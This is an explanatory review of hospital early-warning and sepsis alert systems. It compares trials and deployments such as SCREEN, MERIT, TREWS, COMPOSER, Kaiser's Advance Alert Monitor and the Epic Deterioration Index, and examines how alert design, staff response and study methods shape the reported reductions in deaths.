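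Developers have chosen very different lengths for the silence after an alert. The system in *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure* (2019), which predicts circulatory failure in intensive care patients up to eight hours ahead, stays silent for only 30 minutes. If the patient's circulation fails and recovers in that time, the system can sound a new alarm 25 minutes later. *P-WIN deployment* used a 12-hour silence for a model that predicts up to 24 hours ahead. Developers could also let a higher score break the silence. In the invented example, Patient A's score of 38 at 18:00 would then trigger an alert even under the 12-hour rule, because it is higher than the 31 that began the silence.

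A fixed silence also begins whether or not anyone has seen the patient. At Mott Children's Hospital in Michigan, the sepsis alert in the intensive care unit kept repeating until a nurse completed a screening form. This ties the silence to a check, but it also creates work. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* found that some of the excess repeat alerts came from forms that nurses had not completed as the software required. Alerts often sounded after bedside staff had already recognised severe sepsis, and routine breathing treatments set off about 15% of alerts.

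## Randomised trials of warning systems

The tests described so far measure how well a score identifies patients who will get worse, but not whether showing staff the score reduces deaths. Finding that out requires a trial that assigns the alerts at random, and few researchers have run one. Of 11 studies of sepsis models covered in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition*, only three reported what happened to patients as well as how accurate the model was.

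In the existing trials, a warning system's accuracy is a poor guide to its benefit. SCREEN, a Saudi trial, found fewer deaths with an alert based on three bedside observations, while some systems that had appeared accurate made no clear difference.

### Why an accurate alert may not help

An accurate alert identifies a patient who is really in danger, but it saves a life only if someone responds, the response includes something staff would not have done in time without the alert, and the treatment works.

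In an invented example, 1,000 patients are about to deteriorate. A crude alert flags 400 of them and leads staff to treat 100 earlier than they would have without it. A more accurate alert flags 800, but doctors are already treating most of them, so only 40 get earlier treatment. If earlier treatment saves one patient in ten, the crude alert saves ten lives and the accurate one saves four.

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports a trial in a Thai emergency department where the model had an AUROC of 0.93, far better than simple checklists on the same patients. The median time from triage to antibiotics fell only from 50 minutes to 46, and the share of patients treated within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%. The staff were already quick, so even a perfect alert could have saved little time. The same review reports another trial, of 598 emergency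 patients with sepsis, in which a warning flag came with an automatic message to a pharmacist. Antibiotics took 2.3 hours with the flag and message, compared with 3.0 hours with standard care.

An alert can also reach someone who can't do much about it. *Predicting Patient Deterioration* describes a trial of 19,116 patients that Bailey and others ran at one US hospital. The software sent alerts to the nurse manager in real time, and the alerts were highly specific for death and transfer to intensive care. Patients whose alerts were sent were as likely to die or move to intensive care as patients whose alerts were not sent.

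### How a stepped-wedge trial works

Researchers testing an alert usually run a cluster trial, which randomises whole wards or hospitals instead of single patients. If they randomised patients individually, a nurse who had learned from one patient's alerts might watch the next patient more closely, even if that patient's alerts were hidden.

In a stepped-wedge cluster trial, all wards start without the alert and switch to it in random order until every ward has it. Hospitals like this design because no ward permanently goes without the alert, and they can train staff a few wards at a time. The drawback is that most of the data with the alert come from later months than the data without it.

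The table below shows invented death rates for two wards of equal size. Without the alert, the rate on both would rise from 2% to 3% and then 4% as sicker patients arrive. The alert prevents a fifth of deaths.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward A | 2.0%, hidden | 2.4%, active | 3.2%, active |
| Ward B | 2.0%, hidden | 3.0%, hidden | 3.2%, active |

The average death rate is 2.3% with hidden alerts and 2.9% with active ones, so a simple comparison makes a helpful alert look harmful. The two wards have the same death rates in periods 1 and 3, when their alerts are both hidden or both active. In period 2 only Ward A's alert is active, and its death rate is a fifth lower than Ward B's. The statistical model for a real trial combines many such comparisons. Its estimate can still be wrong if death rates follow different trends in different wards, for example if Ward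 B alone takes in patients with a new disease in period 2.

### The SCREEN alert and who had to answer it

The SCREEN trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021 in five Saudi hospitals that share a records system. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021) describes the plan. The trial randomly assigned 45 wards to nine groups of five. The alert ran in silent mode in all the wards for the first two months. One more group then switched to visible alerts at each step, while the remaining wards stayed in silent mode.

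The rule was qSOFA, a checklist that gives a patient one point for a systolic blood pressure of 100 or less, one for 22 or more breaths a minute, and one for any reduction in consciousness. Two points within 12 hours set off the alert. qSOFA is much cruder than NEWS. The patient in the earlier example, who scored 7 on NEWS and needed an emergency assessment, would have scored only one point on qSOFA and not set off the alert.

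The response to an alert was more elaborate than the rule that triggered it. The bedside nurse saw a pop-up with instructions to notify the patient's doctors and record that a physician had received the message. The charge nurse got a sound and a message on a handheld device. When a doctor opened the patient's file, another pop-up required them to assess the patient and answer whether the patient's condition was consistent with sepsis. Their answer determined how long the alert was silenced, 24 hours for "yes" and 12 for "no". If they chose "remind me later", the alert came back the next time someone opened the file.

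*Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* (Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2021) gives targets of 15 minutes for a nurse to acknowledge an alert and 30 minutes for a doctor. Ward managers could see response times on a live dashboard, and teams received reports every two weeks. Staff were trained before their ward switched to the alerts. Doctors decided on the treatment.

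Before the trial, the researchers worked out how much good such an alert could do. In the previous year, 18.3% of ward patients had met the rule and 8.16% of those had died, so about 1.49% of all ward patients had both met the rule and died. The researchers assumed that 90% of these deaths were among patients with sepsis and that earlier treatment would prevent half of them:

1.49% × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.67%

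Cutting the overall death rate from 3.13% to 2.46% would require treatment to prevent half the deaths from sepsis among alerted patients, which is a large effect to expect from an on-screen alert.

### What happened to the patients in SCREEN

The researchers published the results in *JAMA* in December 2024. They analysed 60,055 patients, fewer than the 65,250 planned. The figures below come from Critical Care Reviews. The ratios are adjusted for differences between wards and over time. A ratio below 1 means the outcome was less common with the active alert. The 95% interval gives the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

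| Outcome | Active alert | Hidden alert | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | 0.85 (0.77–0.93) |
| Drugs to raise blood pressure | 2.9% | 2.8% | 0.86 (0.78–0.94) |
| Admission to intensive care | 6.0% | 5.1% | 1.03 (0.94–1.13) |
| Emergency calls for cardiac arrest | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.24 (1.02–1.50) |
| New kidney replacement therapy, such as dialysis | 4.5% | 3.6% | 1.20 (1.11–1.31) |
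| New *C. difficile* bowel infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.30 (1.03–1.65) |
| New multidrug-resistant bacteria | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.88 (0.78–0.99) |

After adjustment, patients on wards with the active alert were 15% less likely to die in hospital. This equals one death prevented for every 206 patients screened (interval 140 to 425).

Some other outcomes got worse, including *C. difficile* infections, cardiac arrest calls and the need for kidney treatment. *C. difficile* often follows antibiotic treatment, and 80.8% of patients with an active alert started a new antibiotic during their ward stay, compared with 72.2% of patients with a hidden one. But more antibiotics should also have led to more resistant bacteria, and those became less common. *Electronic sepsis screening and mortality* adds that the extra cardiac arrest calls may not reflect more cardiac arrests. The rise in kidney treatment is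 harder to dismiss. A ratio of 1.20, applied to the rate on wards with hidden alerts, means about one extra patient needing it for every 150 screened, more than the number of deaths prevented.

### How far to trust the fall in deaths

Without adjustment, the death rate did not fall. With the active alert, 937 of 29,442 patients died, compared with 961 of 30,613 with the hidden one. The whole benefit comes from the statistical adjustment, as in the invented table.

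There were good reasons to adjust for differences between the two groups. The pandemic began a few months into the trial, when most wards still had hidden alerts, and continued as they switched to active ones. Of the patients with the active alert, 11.8% had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of the others, and more of them had weakened immune systems. Similar death rates in a sicker group could well mean that the alert helped.

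The estimate of how much the alert helped depends on whether the statistical model removed the right amount of the pandemic's effect. The analysis plan adjusted for whether a ward was treating COVID-19 patients and modelled the periods as random effects, which pulls each period's estimate towards the average. This method may not fully remove the effect of a shock as large as a pandemic, and the remaining error could make the alert look better or worse than it was. Critical Care Reviews rates the trial's internal validity as moderate for reasons like this.

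The change in care also seems too small to explain the full estimated benefit. Preventing one death per 206 patients would mean about 143 fewer deaths among the patients with the active alert, but only 4,299 of them triggered it. Of those, 14.4% received intravenous fluids within 12 hours, compared with 6.8% when the alert was hidden, or about 330 extra patients. About 370 extra patients started new antibiotics at some point. If antibiotics explained the whole benefit, they would have had to save nearly four in ten of those extra patients, which is hard to believe. At the cautious end of the interval, the alert prevented about 70 deaths, which is easier to accept but still a lot.

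The alert may have helped in ways those counts don't measure, because a nurse and a doctor who have to talk about a patient may notice a problem other than sepsis. Deaths fell among patients both with and without a documented infection. This fits that explanation, but it would also fit a time trend that the model did not remove, since such a trend would affect both groups. Deaths among patients who never set off an alert would be more informative, because the alert itself could not have helped them.

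SCREEN is therefore reasonable evidence that a simple alert with a well-organised response can reduce deaths, but weaker evidence that the reduction is as large as 15%.

### MERIT: more emergency calls but no clear benefit

*Demonstrating the benefit of medical emergency teams (MET) proves more difficult than anticipated* (Chrysochoou and Gunn, 2006) summarises the MERIT trial, published in 2005, which tested the response to warnings more than the warning score itself. Twelve of 23 Australian hospitals introduced a medical emergency team, with at least one doctor and a nurse from the emergency department or intensive care. Staff at these hospitals had four months of training and carried the criteria for calling the team on their ID badges. The other 11 hospitals kept their existing cardiac arrest teams.

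Hospitals with the new teams had 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, nearly three times the 3.1 at hospitals without them. But the main outcome, the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned intensive care admissions, was 5.31 per 1,000 admissions with the teams and 5.86 without, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Chrysochoou and Gunn think the trial was probably too small. Bad outcomes were rarer than expected and varied more between hospitals, and the trial team later estimated that it would have needed more than 100 hospitals. Staff also often didn't call the medical emergency team. Of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care, only 30% had a visit from the emergency team. By comparison, a hospital studied in *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* spent 12 months preparing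 and had 48.7 calls per 1,000 patients.

The hospitals without teams also improved during the trial. Chen, Hemming and colleagues (2015), in *Secular trends and evaluation of complex interventions*, call this a rising tide, in which concern about a problem spreads through a whole health system and leads even the comparison hospitals to improve. They distinguish it from contamination, in which the comparison group picks up the new practice from the study itself. They consider contamination unlikely in MERIT because the comparison hospitals agreed not to publicise the trial or change their arrest teams. Chrysochoou and Gunn are less sure, since staff could have read about emergency teams elsewhere. Under Chen and Hemming's definition, though, that would count as part of the rising tide. Five of the 11 comparison hospitals had introduced a team by 2005, according to *Introduction of Medical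 Emergency Teams in Australia and New Zealand*.

A later analysis suggested that the teams helped most where care had been worst. *Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams* (Chen, Flabouris and colleagues, 2009) found that among hospitals with teams, each additional ten bad outcomes per 1,000 admissions before the trial went with an improvement about six per 1,000 larger. But the baseline lasted only two months, and a hospital with an unusually bad two months will tend to improve whatever it does. Cardiac arrests showed the same pattern at the hospitals without teams, but the combined outcome did not. It barely changed at the comparison hospital with the highest starting rate (14.4 to 15.0), while at the two worst hospitals with teams it fell from 15.4 to 5.9 and from 19.8 to 12.4. The teams may therefore have had some real effect, but the evidence depends heavily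 on a few hospitals.

MERIT's main outcome may also have hidden a benefit. Most of the events it counted were unplanned intensive care admissions, and a good emergency team may send more patients to intensive care.

### EPOCH: a good score and very few deaths

The EPOCH trial, published in 2018, tested the Bedside Paediatric Early Warning System, a score for children in hospital. *Adherence to the bedside paediatric early warning system (BedsidePEWS) in a pediatric tertiary care hospital* describes an earlier study in which the score had an AUROC of 0.88. EPOCH covered 144,539 discharges from 21 hospitals in seven countries, of which ten hospitals used the score and 11 did not.

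There were 1.93 deaths per 1,000 discharges with the score and 1.56 without it. After adjustment for the hospitals' starting rates, the odds of death were almost identical (odds ratio 1.01, interval 0.61 to 1.69). In a secondary result, the rate of serious deterioration before a late transfer to intensive care was 23% lower with the score.

Too few children died in EPOCH to establish whether the score reduces deaths. The rates imply roughly 250 deaths in total, and the confidence interval runs from a 39% reduction in the odds of death to a 69% increase, a range that includes a benefit as large as SCREEN's. A commentator in HCPLive's *Bedside pediatric early warning system does not reduce all-cause mortality* made the same point and suggested combining deaths with other outcomes. Hospitals therefore have no reason from EPOCH to expect fewer deaths with the score, but the trial doesn't show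 that SCREEN's simpler alert works better.

### CONCERN and what nurses already suspect

A recent year-long trial tested CONCERN, a machine-learning system, in 74 hospital units in two US health systems. The system calculates an hourly risk score for each patient from patterns in how nurses record their work, and shows it to the care team as green, yellow or red. For example, a nurse who is worried about a patient may check vital signs more often than scheduled, or in the middle of the night, when staff usually let patients sleep.

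NEJM Journal Watch reports that in about 60,000 admissions, 0.55% of patients died in hospital in units with CONCERN and 0.95% in units without it, a difference of one death per 250 patients. Liu gives an adjusted hazard ratio (the relative risk of death at any given moment) of 0.64, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.78. Unlike SCREEN's result, this difference is visible in the raw death rates.

Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 25%. The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, had listed reducing such transfers as an aim. If the extra transfers are partly why fewer patients died, MERIT's combined outcome would have counted them against the system.

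A score based on what one person already suspects can still be useful if it reaches someone else who can act. The first Epic sepsis model could alert doctors to sepsis they already suspected, whereas CONCERN picks up nurses' suspicions and shows them to doctors who may not share them yet. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* notes that a nurse's written concerns may not lead to immediate action.

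The system may not work as well everywhere. Discussing the trial in UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason*, the nurse researcher points out that charting habits vary between hospitals, units and even nurses on the same unit. On a hectic shift, nurses may take vital signs on time but enter them late, so the score could lag when the ward is busiest. She also likes that clinicians can look at the display without having to stop and acknowledge an alert. SCREEN's alerts interrupted people until they answered, so the two trials don't point to one best way of showing a warning.

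### Can a crude alert do better than an accurate one?

In principle, a less accurate score can help patients more than a better one if staff have to respond to it, and SCREEN and the trial by Bailey and others look like an example. SCREEN used a crude rule, but doctors had to respond to it, and deaths fell after statistical adjustment. Bailey's alerts were highly specific but went to a nurse manager, and outcomes didn't change. However, the two trials took place in different countries and decades, with different patients, and we don't know how SCREEN's wards would have done with the better score. The trials support the claim that a good score isn't enough, but they don't show that accuracy is unimportant.

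A trial can isolate the effect of a score only if both groups get the same response. Arabi and colleagues describe a trial in two intensive care units that came close. Both groups had an electronic sepsis alert, and one also had a machine-learning algorithm. Patients in the group with the algorithm stayed 10.3 days on average, compared with 13.0 in the other group, and fewer of them died. This is a single small trial, but it suggests that a better score can help when staff are already set up to respond. Two other intensive care trials, with 442 and 417 patients, compared electronic sepsis tools with usual care and found no benefit. An alert may add little in intensive care because patients there are already watched closely.

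SCREEN can't separate the effect of its alert from the effects of the training, the dashboards and the managers who monitored response times, because each ward received all of them together. Anyone who wants to copy the result therefore has to copy the whole programme. The sepsis awareness campaign, by contrast, covered all five hospitals from the start, so it may have reduced deaths on every ward without showing up in the comparison.

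Contamination in SCREEN is easier to measure. Nurses acknowledged 12.2% of the alerts that should have been hidden, compared with 73.4% of the active ones. Some patients had moved to a ward with active alerts or were still in hospital when their own ward switched to them, but the analysis counted these patients under their starting condition. This would make the alert's effect look smaller than it was. The researchers planned to repeat the analysis without patients admitted in the 90 days before their ward switched. That would address this problem but not the effects of the pandemic.

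*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sets out the plan for VITAL-MD, a stepped-wedge trial in South Korea that has not yet reported results. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, a non-randomised study, compared patients whom staff reassessed or treated after an alert with patients whom they did not. Doctors may have had good reasons for choosing whom to reassess, so a difference in deaths between those groups can't be credited to the alert alone. VITAL-MD avoids this problem by randomising the wards. Separating the effect of the score from that of the response would take four groups of wards, one for each combination of a simple or advanced score with an optional or required response.

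## Hospitals that tied the alert to a response

Hospitals have mostly introduced warning systems without randomised trials. In the systems with the best reported results, as in SCREEN, a particular person has to deal with each alert. For several of them, reported death rates were roughly 15% to 20% lower. The comparisons behind those figures are weaker evidence than a randomised trial, and some would have shown an improvement even if the software had done nothing.

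| System | Who gets the alert first | How it arrives | Comparison used to judge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREWS, Johns Hopkins | Staff treating the patient | Icon in the patient list | Alerts confirmed within three hours and all others |
| COMPOSER, UC San Diego | Emergency department nurse | On-screen advisory | Before and after |
| Advance Alert Monitor, Kaiser Permanente | Nurse working remotely | Remote monitoring, hidden from ward staff | Hospitals with and without it during a staggered rollout |
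| Epic Deterioration Index, Stanford | Ward nurses and doctors | Alert at a set score | Patients just above and just below that score |
| Epic Deterioration Index, RWJBarnabas | Rapid response team | Message to mobile devices | Before and after |

### From score to bedside in TREWS

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) is a machine-learning model for sepsis from Johns Hopkins University. For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at a 285-bed community hospital that had replaced a simple rule with TREWS. The old rule set off a pop-up when a patient had two signs from the SIRS checklist and one sign of organ dysfunction. One doctor called it "irritating" because it prompted for another lactate test every time someone opened the chart.

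When a patient's risk is high enough and the record also shows a sign of organ dysfunction, TREWS puts an icon beside the patient's name without interrupting anyone. Clicking it opens a page with the reasons for the alert and the state of the patient's treatment. A doctor or other senior clinician then records whether the patient has sepsis. A nurse can look first and pass the alert on if there are signs of a new or worsening infection or an altered mental state.

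Between April 2018 and March 2020, TREWS screened 469,419 encounters at five hospitals and flagged 31,591 of them, or about 13 per hospital per day. A later review of the records found sepsis in 9,805 encounters. The published counts show where the system lost these patients:

| What happened to patients with sepsis | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No alert | 1,772 | 18% |
| Alert, but nobody recorded an evaluation | about 400 | 4% |
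| Alert, and a clinician judged that it wasn't sepsis | about 2,200 | 23% |
| Alert, and a clinician confirmed sepsis | 5,388 | 55% |

Few alerts went unanswered. Far more patients dropped out of the response because a clinician answered the alert and disagreed with it. Some of those clinicians may have been right at the time, if sepsis developed later. A better reminder would do little for these patients, who needed an alert that gave the clinician a more convincing reason to suspect sepsis.

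Clinicians evaluated 89% of TREWS alerts, 53% of them within an hour and 73% within three. Henry and colleagues put the usual response rate for such systems at 6% to 45% in hospitals without dedicated staff to answer alerts. In 2023, staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from Epic's sepsis model, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*.

Accuracy probably helps explain the difference. The later review found that about one in four TREWS alerts was for a patient with sepsis, and clinicians confirmed 38% of the alerts they evaluated. The hospitals had also used past data to set each site's threshold so that the system would catch 80% of cases. Staff could question the developers in training sessions and ask for changes. None of those interviewed fully understood the model, and they didn't think knowing why it had flagged a particular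 patient would change their decision. They trusted it because they had watched it work, or because a colleague or department head had recommended it.

The alert waited for organ dysfunction because clinicians had asked for alerts they could check against the patient in front of them. A prediction with no visible symptoms gave them nothing to check. Waiting shortens the lead time, which would count as a loss in a validation study, but if doctors dismiss the earlier alert, it is less useful than one that comes three hours later.

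Clinicians still showed signs of alert fatigue. They were less likely to evaluate an alert promptly when their unit had received many in the previous 24 hours. They were more likely to dismiss an alert for a patient with sepsis if it came in the evening or at night, or if the patient lacked the typical symptoms. Patients with unusual symptoms may be the ones a doctor is most likely to overlook without an alert, so clinicians may have been more likely to dismiss the alerts that could help most.

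### Whether prompt confirmation saved lives

The main outcome study of TREWS, published by Roy Adams and colleagues in 2022, covered patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics before their alert. It compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with the rest. After adjustment for how ill the patients were and how their illness appeared, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower in the first group, a relative reduction of about 19%.

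Nobody assigned patients to a prompt or a late response, so the two groups may have differed in ways that affected their survival. Suppose 100 patients have typical signs of sepsis and a 10% risk of death, while another 100 have unusual signs and a 20% risk. Doctors promptly confirm 80 of the typical cases and 40 of the unusual ones, and their speed doesn't affect anyone's survival. The expected death rate would still be about 13% among patients confirmed promptly and 17.5% among the rest.

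| | Typical: patients (deaths) | Unusual: patients (deaths) | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed promptly | 80 (8) | 40 (8) | 13.3% |
| Not confirmed promptly | 20 (2) | 60 (12) | 17.5% |

The death rate is 24% lower with prompt confirmation, although no patient benefited from it. Adjustment removes this bias only if the records include whatever made the patients look unusual. They include some of it, such as missing symptoms and laboratory results, but not what a doctor noticed at the bedside. One doctor told Henry and colleagues that the system "can't help you with what it can't see". The bias could also run the other way if doctors confirm sepsis fastest in the patients who look closest to death.

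The figures for antibiotics have a similar problem. Patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had their first antibiotic order 1.85 hours sooner than patients whose alert was late, unanswered or dismissed. But a clinician who believes a patient has sepsis would naturally order antibiotics sooner than one who doesn't. A fairer comparison counts any evaluation within three hours, whatever the clinician decided, and reduces the difference to 1.12 hours. Even that comparison can't separate the effect of the alert from that of an attentive clinician.

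TREWS may also have led to unnecessary treatment. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 10,644 encounters, but only 5,388 of these met the later definition. The rest may include patients with real infections that the definition missed and patients who received antibiotics they didn't need. The developers had no established way to measure over-prescription and left the question for later work. They also had a financial interest in the system. Suchi Saria, the project's senior researcher, founded Bayesian Health, which licensed it, and she, Henry and the university are entitled to a share of the revenue.

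### COMPOSER and the option not to score

COMPOSER, a sepsis model from the University of California San Diego, marks a case "indeterminate" instead of giving a score when the patient's data look unlike anything in its reference data. This can happen because of an error, missing results or a kind of patient not represented in that data. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) developed the model with data from 515,720 patients in two US health systems, as they report in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*.

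The "CO" in the name stands for conformal prediction, a family of methods that compare each new case with a stored set of reference cases. In a simple invented version, the software keeps 999 past patients and gives each a number for how unusual their data are. A new patient arrives, and only 4 of the 999 are at least as unusual. Counting the new patient as well, the share is:

(4 + 1) ÷ (999 + 1) = 0.5%

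If the hospital has set the cutoff at 5%, the software labels this patient indeterminate and gives no score. As long as new patients resemble the reference patients, it will label about 5% of them indeterminate by chance. If that share climbs to 15%, either the patients or the data have changed. A hospital could watch the share for early signs of dataset shift, such as that caused by the arrival of COVID-19, without waiting to learn which patients had sepsis.

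Declining to score patients with unusual readings reduces false alerts, but these patients can be very ill, so the hospital has to decide who looks at indeterminate cases. It also has to include them when it counts missed cases, just as it should include the patients whom Epic's second model couldn't score in their first hour.

Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, tested COMPOSER in two emergency departments, where it sent an on-screen advisory to nurses. They compared 6,217 adults with sepsis from before and after its introduction, between January 2021 and April 2023. The in-hospital death rate fell by 1.9 percentage points (interval 0.3 to 3.5), a relative drop of 17%. Staff completed the recommended set of early sepsis treatments for 5 more patients in every 100.

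The period before the alert included major waves of COVID-19, when hospitals were under unusual strain, so some improvement by 2023 could be expected even without the alert. Boussina and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate what would have happened without COMPOSER, but they studied only two emergency departments in one health system, which leaves little data to check that estimate against.

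An alert can also change which patients count as having sepsis. Suppose a hospital records 1,000 sepsis cases a year and 110 of those patients die. An alert then prompts staff to test more people, and they find 150 more patients with milder sepsis, 5 of whom die, as they would have without the alert. The death rate falls from 11% to 10%, although the alert has saved nobody. Honeyford, Timney and colleagues (2025), in *Digital innovation in healthcare*, saw this pattern in English hospitals. When hospitals introduced a screening tool, recorded sepsis cases and deaths among patients diagnosed with sepsis both rose, but the share who died fell.

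### Remote nurses at Kaiser Permanente

Kaiser Permanente's Advance Alert Monitor places a nurse between the software and the ward. Every hour, the software uses laboratory results, vital signs, other illnesses and time in hospital to estimate each ward patient's risk of dying there or moving unexpectedly to intensive care. It raises an alert when the risk over the next 12 hours reaches 8%. By the formula for choosing thresholds, this threshold treats one catch as worth about 11 needless checks. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar et al., 2020) reports that at that setting the model catches 49% of deteriorations and raises one new alert a day for every 35 patients.

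During a pilot at two hospitals, clinicians could see the scores on a dashboard. Kaiser then hid them from ward staff to prevent alert fatigue. Specially trained nurses now monitor the alerts remotely. When an alert appears, a remote nurse reviews the patient's chart and contacts a rapid response nurse at the hospital, who is on duty for such calls and has no patients of her own. The rapid response nurse assesses the patient and contacts the doctor, who can start emergency treatment, request an urgent palliative care consultation, or both. The remote nurse follows the case and checks that the ward has carried out the agreed steps.

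An ordinary alert can be missed at any of these handovers without anyone noticing. An automated version of NEWS at another health system had no effect on deaths or intensive care admissions, and its evaluators found that ward nurses largely ignored it, according to Escobar and colleagues. At Kaiser, someone outside the ward knows that an alert is open and is responsible for asking what happened.

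Kaiser added the system to 19 more hospitals between August 2016 and January 2019. Escobar and colleagues compared 15,487 hospital stays in which a patient reached the threshold at a hospital with the system with 28,462 in which a patient reached it at a hospital that had yet to start. Within 30 days, 15.8% of the first group and 20.4% of the second had died. After adjustment the difference was 3.8 percentage points, or one death avoided for every 26 patients with an alert. The study also followed patients who never reached the threshold:

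| Adjusted ratio (95% interval) | Patients who reached the threshold | Patients who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days | 0.84 (0.78–0.90) | 0.97 (0.93–1.02) |
| Intensive care within 30 days | 0.91 (0.84–0.98) | 0.94 (0.89–0.99) |
| Rate of leaving hospital | 1.07 (1.03–1.11) | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) |

The right-hand column shows little sign that staff neglected other patients while they answered alerts. Those patients were no more likely to die, though they went home very slightly later.

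Comparing patients who reached the alert threshold with those who didn't also tests whether care was improving for everyone. Deaths fell much more among those who reached it, as they should if the alert helped. The drop in intensive care admissions is weaker evidence. Admissions fell by 9% in one group and 6% in the other, and since an alert can't directly help a patient who never has one, most of that drop probably had another cause.

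Other results make it harder to credit the alerts with the fall in deaths. Escobar and colleagues looked for changes in vital-sign measurement and treatment and found none large enough to matter clinically. They can't say which actions saved patients, and they accept that a broad change in the hospitals' culture could have produced the improvement. Kaiser also randomized the order of only the first three hospitals and chose the order of the other 16 for practical reasons.

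The analysis also counted patients as alive if they had less than 30 days of follow-up data. Every hospital had the system by the last month of the study, so this could only make the alerts look better, but it affects perhaps one in fifteen patients in the alert group and can't explain most of the difference.

The evidence from Kaiser should be weighed against a randomised trial by Kollef and others, which also sent deterioration alerts to a rapid response team. Patients whose alerts reached the team went home sooner, but they were no less likely to die or to need intensive care. Escobar and colleagues acknowledge that the trial's design was stronger, but it had far fewer patients and lacked Kaiser's remote nurses, who followed each case through. On this evidence, Kaiser's programme as a whole probably saved lives, but how much the prediction model contributed is unknown.

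### What a screening nurse saves and costs

In an invented example of screening, software raises 100 alerts, of which 20 are true. A remote nurse spends 5 minutes on each chart and passes on 18 of the true alerts and 22 of the 80 false ones. A bedside check takes 30 minutes.

| | No screening | With screening |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to the ward | 100 | 40 |
| True cases among them | 20 | 18 |
| PPV of a call | 20% | 45% |
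| Bedside time | 50 hours | 20 hours |
| Remote time | 0 | about 8 hours |

Screening saves time when reviewing a chart takes less time than the bedside checks it avoids, averaged over all alerts. Here each review takes 5 minutes and avoids an average of 18, because the nurse holds back 60% of alerts and a bedside check takes 30 minutes. If the nurse held back only 10%, each review would avoid an average of 3 minutes and so take more time than it saved. A hospital might still want the review if ward staff were much scarcer than remote staff.

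The nurse's screening also stops two true cases from reaching the ward. It can't recover patients the software never flagged, so the misses from both steps add up. If the software catches 49% of deteriorations and the nurse passes on 90% of those, the combined sensitivity is about 44%.

It also adds delay. If 12 charts are waiting and each takes 5 minutes, the last patient waits an hour before anyone calls the ward. Kaiser's system predicts 12 hours ahead and doesn't need an immediate response, so this delay is usually acceptable. Epic's second sepsis model gave a median warning of 1.9 hours at one health system, so an hour in a queue would use up more than half of that time.

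Remote nurses are also easier to justify in a large organisation. Kaiser spread the cost of one team over 21 hospitals, and Escobar and colleagues warn that many hospitals couldn't do the same.

### Two ways to use the Epic Deterioration Index

At the Yale hospitals, the Epic Deterioration Index ranked patients less well than NEWS did. But two other health systems have reported better outcomes after tying its alerts to a response.

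Stanford set its version to alert ward nurses and doctors at a score of 65 and asked them to assess the patient together, according to a summary in The Hospitalist. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* used a regression discontinuity design to measure the effect. A patient whose score peaks at 64 and one whose score peaks at 66 are about equally ill, but only the second sets off an alert. If outcomes change abruptly at the threshold, the alert is the most likely reason, because nothing else about the patients should change abruptly there.

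Of 9,938 patients on four wards, 963 were close enough to the threshold for the main analysis. At the threshold, the alert lowered the chance of an escalation in care by 10.4 percentage points. The interval around that estimate ran from 0.8 to 20.1 points, so the benefit could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large.

This design accounts for differences between patients better than a before-and-after study does, and the researchers found no jump in the patients' measured characteristics at the threshold. But it doesn't measure the alert's effect on the sickest patients, whose scores were far above 65. The outcome is also hard to interpret, because an escalation could be a cardiac arrest, a move to intensive care or a call to the rapid response team. If the alert had already brought a doctor to the bedside, the nurse had less reason to call the team, so the count could fall without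 any patient being healthier.

RWJBarnabas Health, in New Jersey, wanted more of those calls. It began testing the index at its main hospital in 2023, made it less sensitive after finding it oversensitive, and set a red alert at a score of 60. Its committee decided to send alerts to the rapid response team instead of the bedside nurse or the patient's doctor, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*. The team receives them on its mobile devices.

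Thomas Nahass and colleagues published the results from 11 hospitals in *NEJM AI* in 2026. They covered 23,132 high-risk patients. The health system's announcement, RWJBarnabas Health (2026), gives these figures:

| High-risk patients | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 23.1% | 18.6% |
| Had a rapid response call | 25.3% | 37.5% |

Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. The extra 12 calls per 100 patients would have counted as harm by Stanford's measure. Both health systems used the same software and reported success, but one had fewer calls to the team and the other had more.

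After adjustment for risk, the odds of death fell by 18%. HIT Consultant (2026) reports this as an 18% fall in mortality, but when deaths are this common, the death rate falls by a smaller percentage than the odds. From a starting rate of 23.1%, the rate would fall to 19.8%, a relative fall of about 14%. The unadjusted odds fell by 24%, so about a quarter of the apparent improvement came from differences between the earlier and later patients.

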